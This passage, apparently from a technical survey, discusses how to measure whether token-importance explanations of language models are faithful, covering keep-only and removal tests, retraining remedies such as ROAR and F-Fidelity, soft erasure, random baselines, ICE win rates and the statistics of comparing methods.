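Besides the zero-retention run, the most useful control is changing part of the kept text. Suppose the fragment "25 limes 32 limes How many" preserves the answer 57. The tester changes 32 to 41 in both the full question and the fragment. If both answers become 66, the model is computing from the kept numbers. If the full question still produces 57, the model is probably reproducing a memorized solution. If only the fragment still produces 57, the model didn't get that answer from the fragment's numbers.

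The same control works on names. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the full question would directly test Feng and colleagues' diagnosis, because a model that ignores the name would still answer "Stanford University".

A model can also answer correctly from the answer options alone. One question in Balepur and colleagues' study asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, on the grounds that the other things belong in a kitchen. When "gas stove" replaced "car engine", it wrongly chose the glass bottle.

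A matching removal test deletes the kept tokens from the full prompt and leaves the rest. The table lists the expected result of each control when a question's top-ranked tokens alone preserve the answer.

| Why the answer survived | Nothing kept | Kept cue altered in the fragment | Kept tokens removed from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs these tokens | changes | answer follows | changes |
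| Guessing, memory or answer options | often survives | answer stays the same | often survives |
| Other cues say the same thing | changes | answer follows | survives |
| The fragment is an accidental trigger | changes | hard to predict | usually survives |

These are tendencies, and any single item can be an exception. The third row is the easiest to misread. If "loved" and "wonderful" both support a positive verdict, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but the model may well have used both. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model could do without the kept tokens, not that it ignored them. Altering the cue distinguishes this case from an accidental trigger. If replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" turns the fragment's answer negative, the model is at least responding to what the word means.

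## What does a changed answer show?

When a model changes its answer after most of its prompt is removed, the selection may have left out tokens the answer depended on. But the answer may also change because the remaining text is broken, even if nothing important is missing. A prompt cut to a fifth of its tokens is unlike most of the text the model saw in training. This is the out-of-distribution objection, and it applies to any test that removes part of an input.

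The fragment "25 limes 32 limes How many" contains both numbers from the limes question and a strong hint about what to do with them. One model might answer 57. Another might reply that the question seems incomplete, or answer 2 because it thinks the question is about groups of limes. Either of the last two replies would count as a changed answer, even though it is hard to pick six better words.

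A tester can check individual failures by repairing the fragment, for example to "There are 25 limes and 32 limes. How many limes are there?" If the model now answers 57, the words carried enough information and the broken text was the problem. It is hard to repair the text without adding content, since even "and" hints at how the two numbers relate. I would use this to diagnose a few failures, not to correct a fidelity score.

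It isn't clear how much such fragments differ from the text a modern language model is trained on. Text from the web includes search queries, headlines and notes that omit most small words, and "25 limes 32 limes How many" could pass for a search query. But a random selection like "Alyssa and picked 12 many in" resembles hardly any text that people write.

### Why unfamiliar text is a problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the fullest statement of the objection for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that someone told that three words are enough for a "positive" verdict will assume this reflects what the model learned from its training data. But training mainly determines how a model handles inputs like those in the training data. On unfamiliar fragments, the output also depends on the model's prior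 (the tendencies that come with its design) and on the random values its weights had before training. Hase and colleagues call explanations "socially misaligned" when these factors influence them in ways that people don't expect.

Suppose a researcher trains two copies of a review classifier that differ only in their starting weights, and both give the same label to every full review. On the fragment "cast the ending", one copy predicts positive and the other negative, because the training data didn't determine how to label such fragments. A ranking that places those three words at the top for a positive review will pass the test on one copy and fail on the other, even though the two copies may treat real reviews the same way.

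To address this, Hase and colleagues train the model on inputs with some tokens removed as well as on full inputs, keeping the same correct labels, so that the shortened inputs in the test resemble the training data. This made their classifiers' accuracy fall less when tokens were removed.

They also compared five ways of removing the same tokens. Since the missing information is the same each time, a larger fall in accuracy suggests a stranger input. The two best ways were to stop the model from attending to the removed tokens and to replace them with a special mask token. Deletion, the usual choice for prompts, was not one of them. Unfortunately, neither of the better options suits a typical chatbot. Most such models never saw a mask token in training, and only someone who runs the model locally can block its attention. (ICE, which the next section covers, compares deletion with replacement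 text.)

Training a model on fragments also requires deciding how it should treat them. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be unsure about reduced inputs, while Hase and colleagues train theirs to keep answering. The same ranking would probably get a lower fidelity with the first kind of training than with the second, even if both models treated full texts identically.

### Retraining on reduced inputs

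Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a different remedy for image classifiers, called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works like this:

1. Score the features of every training and test input.
2. Remove the top-ranked 10 percent from all of them, then do the same with 20 percent, 30 percent and so on.
3. Train a new model on the reduced data at each level.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of models trained after random removal.

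If the ranking is good, models trained after removing the top-ranked tokens should do worse than models trained after removing random ones. Each model is trained on inputs with the same kind of gaps as its test inputs, so the gaps are no longer outside its training data.

ROAR has trouble with redundant text. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a method ranks "great" first, ROAR masks that word, and the retrained model learns to use "liked" instead. Accuracy stays high, just as it would if the method had picked a useless word. So when a ranking fails to beat random removal, ROAR can't show whether the ranking is bad or the data contains redundant cues.

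Recursive ROAR, which produced the earlier scores for attention in BiLSTMs, recomputes the ranking after each round using the newly trained model. That model now depends on "liked", so a faithful method should rank "liked" first, and the next round will mask it.

To check that this works, Madsen and colleagues used artificial data in which they knew the right answer. Each input has 16 features,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

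and its label is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The vectors a and d are the same for every input, while z, η and ε are random. Only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only those four features carry information about the label, and they all carry the same information. With a linear model's weights as the importance scores, Recursive ROAR produced exactly the same curve as removing the features in the ideal order. Ordinary ROAR did not.

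The number of tokens masked in each round also matters. On bAbI-3, a set of synthetic questions about short passages, masking the top 10 percent of tokens (about 30) in a single round left RoBERTa's performance at 65 percent. Masking only ten tokens, one per round, lowered it to 30 percent, because each round masked the cue that the model had switched to.

Retraining creates a new problem because the gaps can reveal the label. Madsen and colleagues imagine that "and" is weak evidence for a positive review, and that a method ranks it highly only in positive reviews. After masking, the only reviews that still contain "and" are negative, so the retrained model can use the word as a perfect sign of a negative review. Its accuracy rises even though it has less text.

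They argue that such a leak can only make a ranking look less faithful than it is. This holds when the test removes the top tokens, because low accuracy then indicates a faithful ranking. If the test keeps the top tokens and retrains on those, I think the leak can make a ranking look more faithful than it is. A method could keep "and" from every positive review and "the" from every negative one, and the retrained model would score perfectly using one meaningless word per review. The selected pixels in Carter and colleagues' image experiment may have leaked their labels in the same way. Retraining is therefore riskier for the keep-only test than for the removal test.

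The more basic objection is that retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. Madsen and colleagues concede this and say that Recursive ROAR evaluates a model architecture on a task, not a particular trained model. If a review contains both "great" and "liked", two models with the same architecture may rely on different words, so an average over retrained models can't show which word the original model relied on.

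The method also requires a lot of training: steps of 10 percent with five random seeds take about 50 training runs for each curve. That is feasible for a small classifier, but Madsen and colleagues expect it to be difficult for large language models.

### Fine-tuning once with random gaps

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a single copy of the model and use it to evaluate every importance method. During fine-tuning, they mask up to 10 percent of each input at random. No importance method influences the masking, so the copy can't learn to infer labels from which parts are masked.

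The evaluation then removes less than a normal fidelity test would. To test whether the top s elements of an input are enough, it keeps all of them and removes a random share of the rest,

α = min( 0.5, 0.1·n / (n − s) )

where n is the number of elements in the input. In other words, it removes half of the lower-ranked elements, but never more than 10 percent of the whole input. It repeats this with 50 random draws and averages the results.

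For a prompt of 100 tokens with 20 selected, half of the other 80 would be 40, which is over the limit, so the test removes only 10. The model receives the 20 selected tokens and 70 others. This keeps the input close to those used in fine-tuning, but the test now shows only whether the model can do without any ten of the unselected tokens, not whether the top 20 are enough by themselves. In a repetitive text, removing any ten may be harmless even if removing all 80 would not be.

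To test which measure is most reliable, Zheng and colleagues created explanations with a known order of quality by mixing more and more random noise into the scores of an established method, up to pure noise. A reliable measure should rank these versions from cleanest to noisiest. The table shows how well each measure's ranking agrees with this order, where 1 means the correct order and −1 means its exact reverse. "Partial removal" is R-Fidelity, an earlier measure that also removes only a random part of the elements but without fine-tuning or the 10 percent limit.

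| Data and test | Plain fidelity | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, top pixels removed | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 images, top pixels kept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensor data, top readings removed | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensor data, top readings kept | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| SST2 sentiment, top tokens removed | 0.94 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |
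| SST2 sentiment, top tokens kept | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The image rows are for GradCAM, a method that highlights regions of a picture. F-Fidelity is the best or joint-best measure in every row. Retraining gives the worst result of all when the test removes GradCAM's top pixels.

On text, plain fidelity needed little improvement. The results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, were also nearly tied. (Three of plain fidelity's BoolQ values are printed with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since they contradict the values next to them.) Zheng and colleagues explain the close results by how well the text models tolerate missing input. Blanking a random 10 percent of each picture lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 73.2 to 41.8 percent, but blanking 10 percent of the tokens lowered one text classifier's accuracy only from 80.9 to 73.3 percent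 and another's from 82.5 to 79.8. They advise measuring this tolerance first and using plain fidelity if the model's accuracy drops only slightly.

This supports the keep-only test, with some reservations. The text classifiers were small networks that chose between two labels, which is very different from a language model writing out a solution to an arithmetic problem. The comparison was also easy because every version came from the same method with a different amount of noise. A measure could rank those versions correctly and still unfairly compare two methods that select different kinds of text.

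Measuring tolerance first requires some care with arithmetic questions. If a tester deletes random words from the limes question, the model may fail because a number is missing. Exempting the numbers and the final question from deletion would better show how much the broken text matters.

F-Fidelity can also estimate how many elements matter, using the test that removes top-ranked elements. Suppose 20 of a prompt's 100 tokens matter equally, the rest don't matter, and the ranking puts those 20 first. The test removes a random half of the top s tokens, but never more than ten.

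| Size of selection (s) | Tokens removed | Important tokens removed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 5 |
| 80 | 10 | 2.5 |

The damage is greatest at s = 20, the true number of important tokens. Beyond that, unimportant tokens dilute the selection. If 30 tokens mattered, the damage would stay level from 20 to 30 and then fall. One end of such a plateau marks the true number and the other depends only on the limit, so the end that stays fixed when the limit changes is the true number. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for a nearly ideal ranking of elements that fall into distinct levels of importance. They confirmed it on images of digits that filled 10 to 25 percent of the frame, but did not try it on text, where importance probably falls off more gradually.

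F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds to evaluate two methods on an image dataset, while ROAR took 7,378. Most of F-Fidelity's time went into its single round of fine-tuning, so its advantage grows with each additional method. The objection to retraining still applies, but less strongly, because the fine-tuned copy starts from the model under test. However, the more of the input the fine-tuning masks, the further the copy's predictions drift from the original model's.

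### Erasing tokens by degrees

In 2023, Zhao and Aletras proposed a softer kind of removal that doesn't change the model's weights. Every token stays in place, but the test erases a random part of its vector, with more erased for tokens that have lower scores. A token with a score of 0.7 keeps about 70 percent of its vector. Unlike top-k selection, this method takes the size of the scores into account.

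Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, study a version for language models, which they credit to later work by Zhao and Shan. In their formula, a single random draw decides the fate of each token. The token keeps its whole vector with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise the vector becomes all zeros. The measure of sufficiency is

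soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

where D is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the erasure, and D₀ is the same distance when every vector is zero. A value of 1 means that the erasure made no difference, and 0 means that it did at least as much harm as erasing everything.

The version with one draw per token gives up much of the original idea, because every token in a given input is either intact or blank, and erasure is gradual only when averaged over many draws. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the erased inputs may still differ from natural text.

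Their main finding is a bias in the comparison between methods. The expected share of tokens that survive is simply the average score,

π̂ = (1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ

for m tokens with scores sᵢ between 0 and 1. A method that gives generous scores keeps more of the text and so looks better. Take a prompt of four tokens. Method A scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and method B scores them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The rankings are identical, but A keeps 2 of the 4 tokens on average and B keeps 1.2.

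The effect is large in practice. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while raw attention kept 17 and Value Zeroing, a method that blanks out tokens one by one, kept 8. Random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than six of the seven real methods. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average equals a common target π:

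(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

In the example, a target of 0.5 requires α = 1 for method A and α = 0.5 for method B. Taking the square root of B's scores gives A's scores, so the two methods get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS (for sufficiency) and π-Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness), and compute them for targets from 0.05 to 0.95. An ordinary top-k test doesn't need this correction because it keeps the same number of tokens for every method.

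After the correction, random scores came last in average sufficiency with both Llama and Mistral, but no method was clearly the best. The methods also beat random scores only when more than about half of the text was kept. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need more context to do the task, or that the methods may rank the top tokens in the wrong order. Another possible reason is that blanking most of a prompt's tokens confuses the model regardless of which tokens remain, which would make a good selection hard to tell from a random one.

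The comprehensiveness results contain a stronger sign of confusion. Comprehensiveness is the distance the output moves when the high-scoring tokens are erased, divided by D₀. It should normally stay below 1, since erasing part of a prompt removes less information than erasing all of it. But with Llama on BoolQ, the averages ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, and even random scores reached 1.89, so erasing some tokens changed the output more than erasing all of them. Missing information alone doesn't easily explain this, although the ratio may exaggerate the effect if the blank prompt produces nearly the same output as the full one.

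Those BoolQ values also distort the comparison of methods. With Llama, Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness over five datasets, 0.919. Without BoolQ, its average is 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of both raw attention and Value Zeroing. Huang and Chan also used these same measures to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses, so a small lead would be weak evidence that it is the better method.

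They also tried holding the model's attention fixed by storing the attention weights from the full prompt and reusing them for every erased version. The damaged text then can't redirect the model's attention, so any change in the output comes mainly from the missing content. This addresses only one of the ways broken text can disturb a model, but it is a useful check, and it tests the original model rather than a retrained one.

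### What remains possible through an API

Someone who can only send text to a vendor's model and read the reply can use very few of these remedies.

| Remedy | What the tester needs | Which model takes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Training on reduced inputs (Hase and colleagues) | control of the training | a model trained for the purpose |
| ROAR and Recursive ROAR | many training runs | a new model at every step |
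| F-Fidelity | one round of fine-tuning | a fine-tuned copy |
| Soft erasure | access to token vectors and output probabilities | the original |
| Partial removal | text in, text out | the original |

Some vendors let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which might make a version of F-Fidelity possible. The customer would have to supply suitable data and represent the gaps in plain text.

Partial removal needs no special access. A tester could keep the top 20 percent of the tokens, delete a random half of the others, and repeat this with several random draws. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on text, partial removal did about as well as F-Fidelity. It requires many calls to the model, and it addresses the same weaker question as F-Fidelity because the model always receives much more than the top-ranked tokens.

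### Does a random baseline cancel the problem?

A random baseline may seem to answer the whole objection. Random selections also produce broken text, so if the top-ranked tokens preserve far more answers than the same number of random ones, the argument goes, the difference must be due to which tokens the method chose.

The reply has some force. Suppose that the harm D(S) from keeping only the selection S is the sum of the harm from missing information, M(S), and the harm from broken text, B(S). The gap between random selection and a method is then

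D(random) − D(method) = [M(random) − M(method)] + [B(random) − B(method)]

and the second bracket disappears if both selections break the text equally. Real harms won't add up this neatly, but the formula shows what the reply assumes.

The random curve can also limit how much of a loss can be blamed on broken text. In FrugalPrompt, keeping a random half of each film review lowered o3-mini's accuracy by only about seven points, and that drop includes harm from both missing cues and broken text. The much larger loss with DecompX's top half is hard to blame on broken text in general, since a random half is presumably no less broken. For GSM8K, the random curve gives no useful limit, because random deletion also removes the numbers.

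The reply fails when methods differ in how badly they break the text. If a tester keeps m of n words at random, the expected number of separate pieces is

m · (n − m + 1) / n

Keeping 20 words out of 100 at random leaves about 16 separate pieces, most of them single words. A method that selects whole phrases rather than scattered words might leave only four or five pieces, which are much easier to read. It could therefore beat the random baseline even if its phrases were no more relevant than others.

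Something like this probably happened with the CIFAR-100 images. When the test removed the top pixels, plain fidelity ranked GradCAM's explanations almost in reverse, with noisier versions ahead of cleaner ones. GradCAM highlights smooth regions, so removing its top pixels leaves a hole in an otherwise normal picture. Adding noise scatters the removed pixels across the whole image, and the classifier handled scattered gaps poorly. Random selection did more damage because it disrupted the image more, so GradCAM would have looked worse than chance by comparison.

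In the keep-only test, the same difference favours GradCAM, since a connected region is easier to recognize than scattered pixels. The perfect scores for keeping the top pixels may therefore be partly due to how those pixels were arranged. Zheng and colleagues don't separate the two effects. On another image collection, plain fidelity ranked GradCAM's versions almost correctly in both tests, so the size of the problem evidently varies.

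For text, a better baseline would match how the selected words are grouped as well as how many there are. The selection "25 limes 32 limes How many" has three two-word pieces, so a matched random draw would also take three two-word pieces from the question, such as "and Mike", "Tom picked" and "were picked". An ordinary random draw of six of the question's 20 words leaves 4.5 pieces on average. The matched pieces can still differ in how well they fit together, but a method could no longer beat the baseline just by keeping neighbouring words. This baseline needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works through an API.

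When removing tokens damages the text so badly that the model fails whichever tokens are kept, comparing a ranking with a baseline doesn't help. The curves lie close together at the bottom of the plot, and a good ranking looks no better than a bad one. Telling them apart requires keeping a larger share of the tokens.

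## When is a gap between two curves large enough to trust?

A ranking can beat a random selection because it found the right tokens or because the test questions happened to suit it. Its lead may also depend on what the tester substituted for the missing tokens. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much such choices change the result for token scores from attention and from gradients.

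### Fifty random selections for each text

ICE, short for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, measures how much of the model's confidence a selection retains. Let s(x) be the model's score for its answer on the full text, s(r) its score when only the selection r remains, and s(∅) its score when it gets the instruction with an empty text. Normalized score retention is

NSR(r) = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

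A value of 1 means that the selection supports the answer as well as the full text does, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty text.

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.50 for an empty text and 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive" alone, so those two words retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 of the signal.

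The program then draws 50 random selections of the same size from the same text. The win rate is the share of them that the ranked selection beats, which in the example is 46 of 50, or 92 percent. The p-value estimates how often a random selection would do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random selections that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

This gives 5/51, or 0.098. On a single text, the 92 percent is therefore not significant at the customary 0.05 level, which requires at least 49 wins out of 50, although Basu and Chakraborty call it strong evidence of faithfulness.

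Very short texts lower the win rate because random draws often match the selection, and ICE doesn't count ties as wins. The example has five words and therefore ten possible pairs, so about five of the 50 random draws will be the selection itself. Even the best pair would win only 90 percent of the time on average. If the selection were one word out of five, a method with no skill would win 40 percent of the time, not 50. The effect shrinks quickly as texts get longer (49 percent for two words out of ten). In a same-answer test it would persist in longer texts, because every item scores 0 or 1 and many comparisons are ties. Counting each tie as half a win solves this.

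Fifty draws are also too few for judging many texts one at a time. ICE uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the texts declared significant to 10 percent. For i of 500 texts to pass together, their p-values must all be at most 0.10 · i/500. The smallest possible p-value with 50 draws is 1/51, so even a text that beats every random selection can pass only if at least 98 others pass too.

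This probably explains a strange pattern in Basu and Chakraborty's BERT results, which used 100 draws and so had a minimum of 50 texts out of 500. Of 20 combinations of method and dataset, 17 had exactly 0 percent significant texts, and the other three had 11.4, 33.2 and 57.4 percent. Where the reported figure is 0 percent, the method could still have beaten all 100 random selections on up to 49 texts. More draws would fix this, but the average win rate over all texts is more useful.

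### Deleting tokens or replacing them

The main experiments covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. The English datasets were SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDb (full reviews), e-SNLI (sentence pairs) and AG News (news topics), with 500 texts each. The experiments always selected the top 20 percent of tokens. The attention scores were averages over all layers and heads.

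Basu and Chakraborty ran every test twice, once deleting the unselected tokens and once replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that indicate a label. With replacement, the film example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", its score falls to 0.61, and its NSR drops from 0.79 to 0.39. The win rate falls from 92 to 68 percent, although the selected words are the same.

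These are some of the win rates for attention, in percent.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1, IMDb | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDb | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, IMDb | 94.9 | 96.3 |

The results from deletion and replacement differ most in the first row. A tester who used only deletion would conclude that attention explains Llama 3.2's answers very well, while one who used only replacement would conclude that attention does worse than chance. Gradient scores for the same model and dataset won about 83 percent of the time with both methods, so the evidence for them is much better.

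Basu and Chakraborty argue that faithfulness depends on the removal method. It seems more accurate to say that the measurement of faithfulness depends on it, since the model processed the original text the same way regardless of which method the tester used afterwards. The dependence is also less general than one would expect from the 44-point gap. In half of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the two win rates for attention are within three points of each other, and the four largest gaps all come from Llama models. In five combinations, changing the removal method moved the win rate across 55 percent, the level Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence.

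Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts, but on full reviews replacement was higher for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves badly broken text, while replacement keeps the length natural. A weakness of replacement is that the borrowed words may point to another answer. In a check of 490 texts, 3.7 percent contained label-related words that the filter had missed, and the win rate on these differed by three points, which was not statistically significant.

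They advise reporting both methods and treating a disagreement as uncertainty. This is sensible, but two removal methods can also agree because they share a flaw. Both of these leave the selected words scattered among gaps or irrelevant text.

### Explanations that lose to random tokens

Two scoring methods, seven models and four English datasets give 56 results under deletion. In 18 of them, the explanation scored worse than random selections more often than it scored better. Fourteen of those 18 used gradients. For one short review that praised a film as gorgeous and witty, the gradient method selected only the word "a" and did no better than any random selection.

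About half of these 18 failures are too small to trust. Nine of the win rates lie between 45 and 50 percent, and Basu and Chakraborty's 95 percent confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points either way. Those intervals are wider than 500 texts should produce at any win rate, so the usable number of texts may have been smaller. The clearest English failure is GPT-2's gradient on e-SNLI, with a win rate of 29.5 percent.

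Comparison with random selections can still show that a high raw score is misleading. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from models' written reasoning and judged the results by win rate, meaning how often the chosen steps beat random ones. These verdicts differed from those based on ERASER's raw comprehensiveness score in 53 cases, and in 49 of them only the raw score was good. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, the raw score was 0.95 because removing almost any steps damaged the output, but the win rate was only 19 percent. The number of disagreements depends on the chosen cut-offs (0.5 for the raw score and 55 percent for the win rate), but the Llama results are far from both.

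A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the win. Gradient scores for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI have a higher win rate than attention scores for Llama 3.2 (97.2 percent compared with 86.4 percent), but they beat the random average by a smaller margin (2.50 standard deviations compared with 3.77).

### The retained share and an unexplained discrepancy

The better method can change with the number of tokens kept. These are GPT-2's win rates on German text, in percent.

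| Method | 10% kept | 20% kept | 30% kept | 40% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47.2 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| Gradient | 54.5 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 42.0 |

Gradient leads by 7 points when 10 percent of tokens are kept, and attention leads by almost 25 points at 50 percent. Attention's steady rise looks like a real trend. Gradient's lead at 10 percent is less certain because both methods are close to chance there.

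But the experiment that produced these figures disagrees with the main results, even where both use GPT-2 and keep 20 percent of the tokens.

| Language and method | Main results | Experiment varying k |
|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 15.8 | 49.0 |
| French, gradient | 14.8 | 49.6 |
| German, attention | 49.1 | 52.7 |
| German, gradient | 34.2 | 46.2 |

GPT-2's French explanations are among the worst in the study in the first column, but indistinguishable from chance in the second. Sampling error cannot account for this difference, since the confidence interval for the 15.8 runs from 11.2 to 20.4. English reviews translated into French gave a third figure for attention, 37.6, but those were different texts, which could explain why the result differed.

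Basu and Chakraborty don't explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is the wording of the instruction, which they varied in a separate English test. GPT-2's win rate for attention ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 percent across five wordings on SST-2, and its win rate for gradients from 14.7 to 68.6 percent across three wordings on e-SNLI. If the French experiments used different instructions, a change from 16 to 49 percent would not be surprising.

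GPT-2 may be unusually sensitive because it can barely do these tasks. It got about a third of the e-SNLI items right, no better than guessing among three labels. When the text hardly affects the answer, a ranking has little to explain. The French result is weak evidence about French or about attention until someone reproduces it, and the German crossover needs the same caution.

### How many questions are enough?

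Every fidelity score is an estimate from a limited set of questions. With N questions and a fidelity of F, the standard error is

SE = √( F · (1 − F) / N )

At a fidelity of 0.5 with 200 questions, the standard error is 0.035, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.57. With 33 questions, the standard error is 0.087. Testing more models on the same questions doesn't help much, because a method that does well on a question with one model may do well on it with every model. Shilpika and colleagues evaluated eight models on seven prompts. Seven prompts are enough to study each one closely, but in a fidelity test one changed answer would move the score by 0.14.

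Two methods tested on the same questions allow a more sensitive comparison. Questions on which both preserve the answer, or neither does, say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of questions on which only method A preserves the answer, and c the number on which only method B does. The gap in fidelity is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

SE(gap) = √( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N

Suppose method A preserves 116 of 200 answers and method B preserves 100, a gap of 0.08. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.050, which is too large to conclude that A is better. If we instead compare the methods input by input, the result depends on how often one preserves an answer that the other doesn't.

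| | Methods usually agree | Methods often differ |
|---|---|---|
| Only A preserves the answer | 24 | 60 |
| Only B preserves the answer | 8 | 44 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| p-value | 0.007 | 0.14 |

The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would split the b + c questions at least this unevenly (McNemar's exact test). The same gap is convincing in the first column but could easily be due to chance in the second. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two fidelity scores, so a paper should also report b and c.

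A tester can use the same reasoning to choose how many questions to include. If two methods differ on 30 percent of the questions and the true gap is 0.10, about 230 questions give an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level.

The random baseline adds noise of its own. If a random draw has a 30 percent chance of preserving each answer, then with 200 questions and one draw per question, the draws alone give a standard error of 0.032. Ten draws per question reduce it to 0.010. More draws don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

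The results at the five retained shares are correlated, because the same questions and many of the same tokens appear in each. A lead at all five is therefore weaker evidence than a lead in five independent tests. A tester who checks every share and reports the largest gap will find false leads too often, so it is better to choose one share or one summary of the curve in advance. To estimate the uncertainty of a summary, the tester can draw N questions at random from the original N, allowing repeats, recompute both curves on them, and repeat this about a thousand times. This procedure, called the bootstrap, keeps each question's results at all retained shares together.

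### When the full prompt disagrees with itself

A model that samples its answers may respond differently to the same full prompt. If it gives answer a with probability pₐ, two runs agree with probability

Σₐ pₐ²

Suppose the model answers 57 to the limes question nine times in ten and 50 otherwise. Two runs on the full prompt would then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. A selection of tokens that left the model's behaviour unchanged would also score 0.82, so it would be wrong to read that score as an 18 percent loss.

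The remedy is to run every full prompt a second time and score the new answer as if it came from a perturbed prompt. This gives the curve's true value at a retained share of 100 percent. If 80 percent of the questions always get the same answer and each of the rest is equally likely to get either of two answers, that value is 0.90, so a method with a fidelity of 0.85 is close to the ceiling.

A fragment can match the stored answer more often than the full prompt does. One that made the model answer 57 every time would match it in 90 percent of cases. Taking the majority answer of five full-prompt runs as the stored answer also helps, because 57 then becomes the stored answer about 99 percent of the time. A selection that changed nothing would then score about 0.89.

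Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation. The slight differences between runs on GPUs then matter only when two next tokens are almost equally probable, but one changed token early in a long solution can change the result. The second run takes little extra effort even at temperature 0.

### Mistakes by the judge

If a language model decides whether two answers match, its errors usually make a gap look smaller. Let t be the share of true matches that the judge recognizes, and f the share of non-matches that it wrongly accepts. The measured fidelity is

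F_measured = t · F + f · (1 − F)

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a true fidelity of 0.70 is measured as 0.695 and one of 0.40 as 0.44, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.255. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by t − f, which is 0.85 here. A tester who knows both rates can recover the true fidelity as (F_measured − f) / (t − f).

This correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both methods. Random selections tend to produce more rambling or hesitant answers, which might be harder to judge. If both methods had a true fidelity of 0.50, but the judge wrongly accepted 10 percent of one method's non-matches and 20 percent of the random baseline's, the first would score 0.525 and the baseline 0.575, so the baseline would look better.

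Recent papers on token importance offer only indirect evidence about how accurate such judges are, because they use language models for the different task of marking which tokens should matter. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking to mark the evidence for 2,000 questions. The two models agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that either is right.

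*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) had GPT-4.1 rank the important words in each text, and two annotators did the same by hand for 100 texts from each dataset. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the annotators was 0.54 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61 to 0.72, so GPT-4.1 did almost as well as a person.

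Deciding whether two solutions both end in 57 is much easier, and a judge is probably more accurate at it. None of these figures can be used for t and f, but a tester can estimate both by checking about 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs by hand, drawn from every method in the comparison. If t is 0.95 and f is 0.10, the standard errors will be about 0.02 and 0.03. For arithmetic, a short program that extracts the final number may replace the judge.

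Both papers also judge token rankings against their labels, which mainly tests plausibility, not faithfulness. On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between a selection's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked.

### Reducing a curve to one number

Papers often summarize a curve by an area, which in practice is an average over the points. Samek and colleagues used the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) for images, and Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) apply it to text in *Normalized AOPC*. They remove a text's N tokens one at a time until none is left, and average the resulting drops in the model's output. Removing the most important tokens first tests comprehensiveness, for which a large area is better. Removing the least important first tests sufficiency, for which a small area is better. This second order applies the keep-only test at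 every retained share, because after N − m removals only the top m tokens remain.

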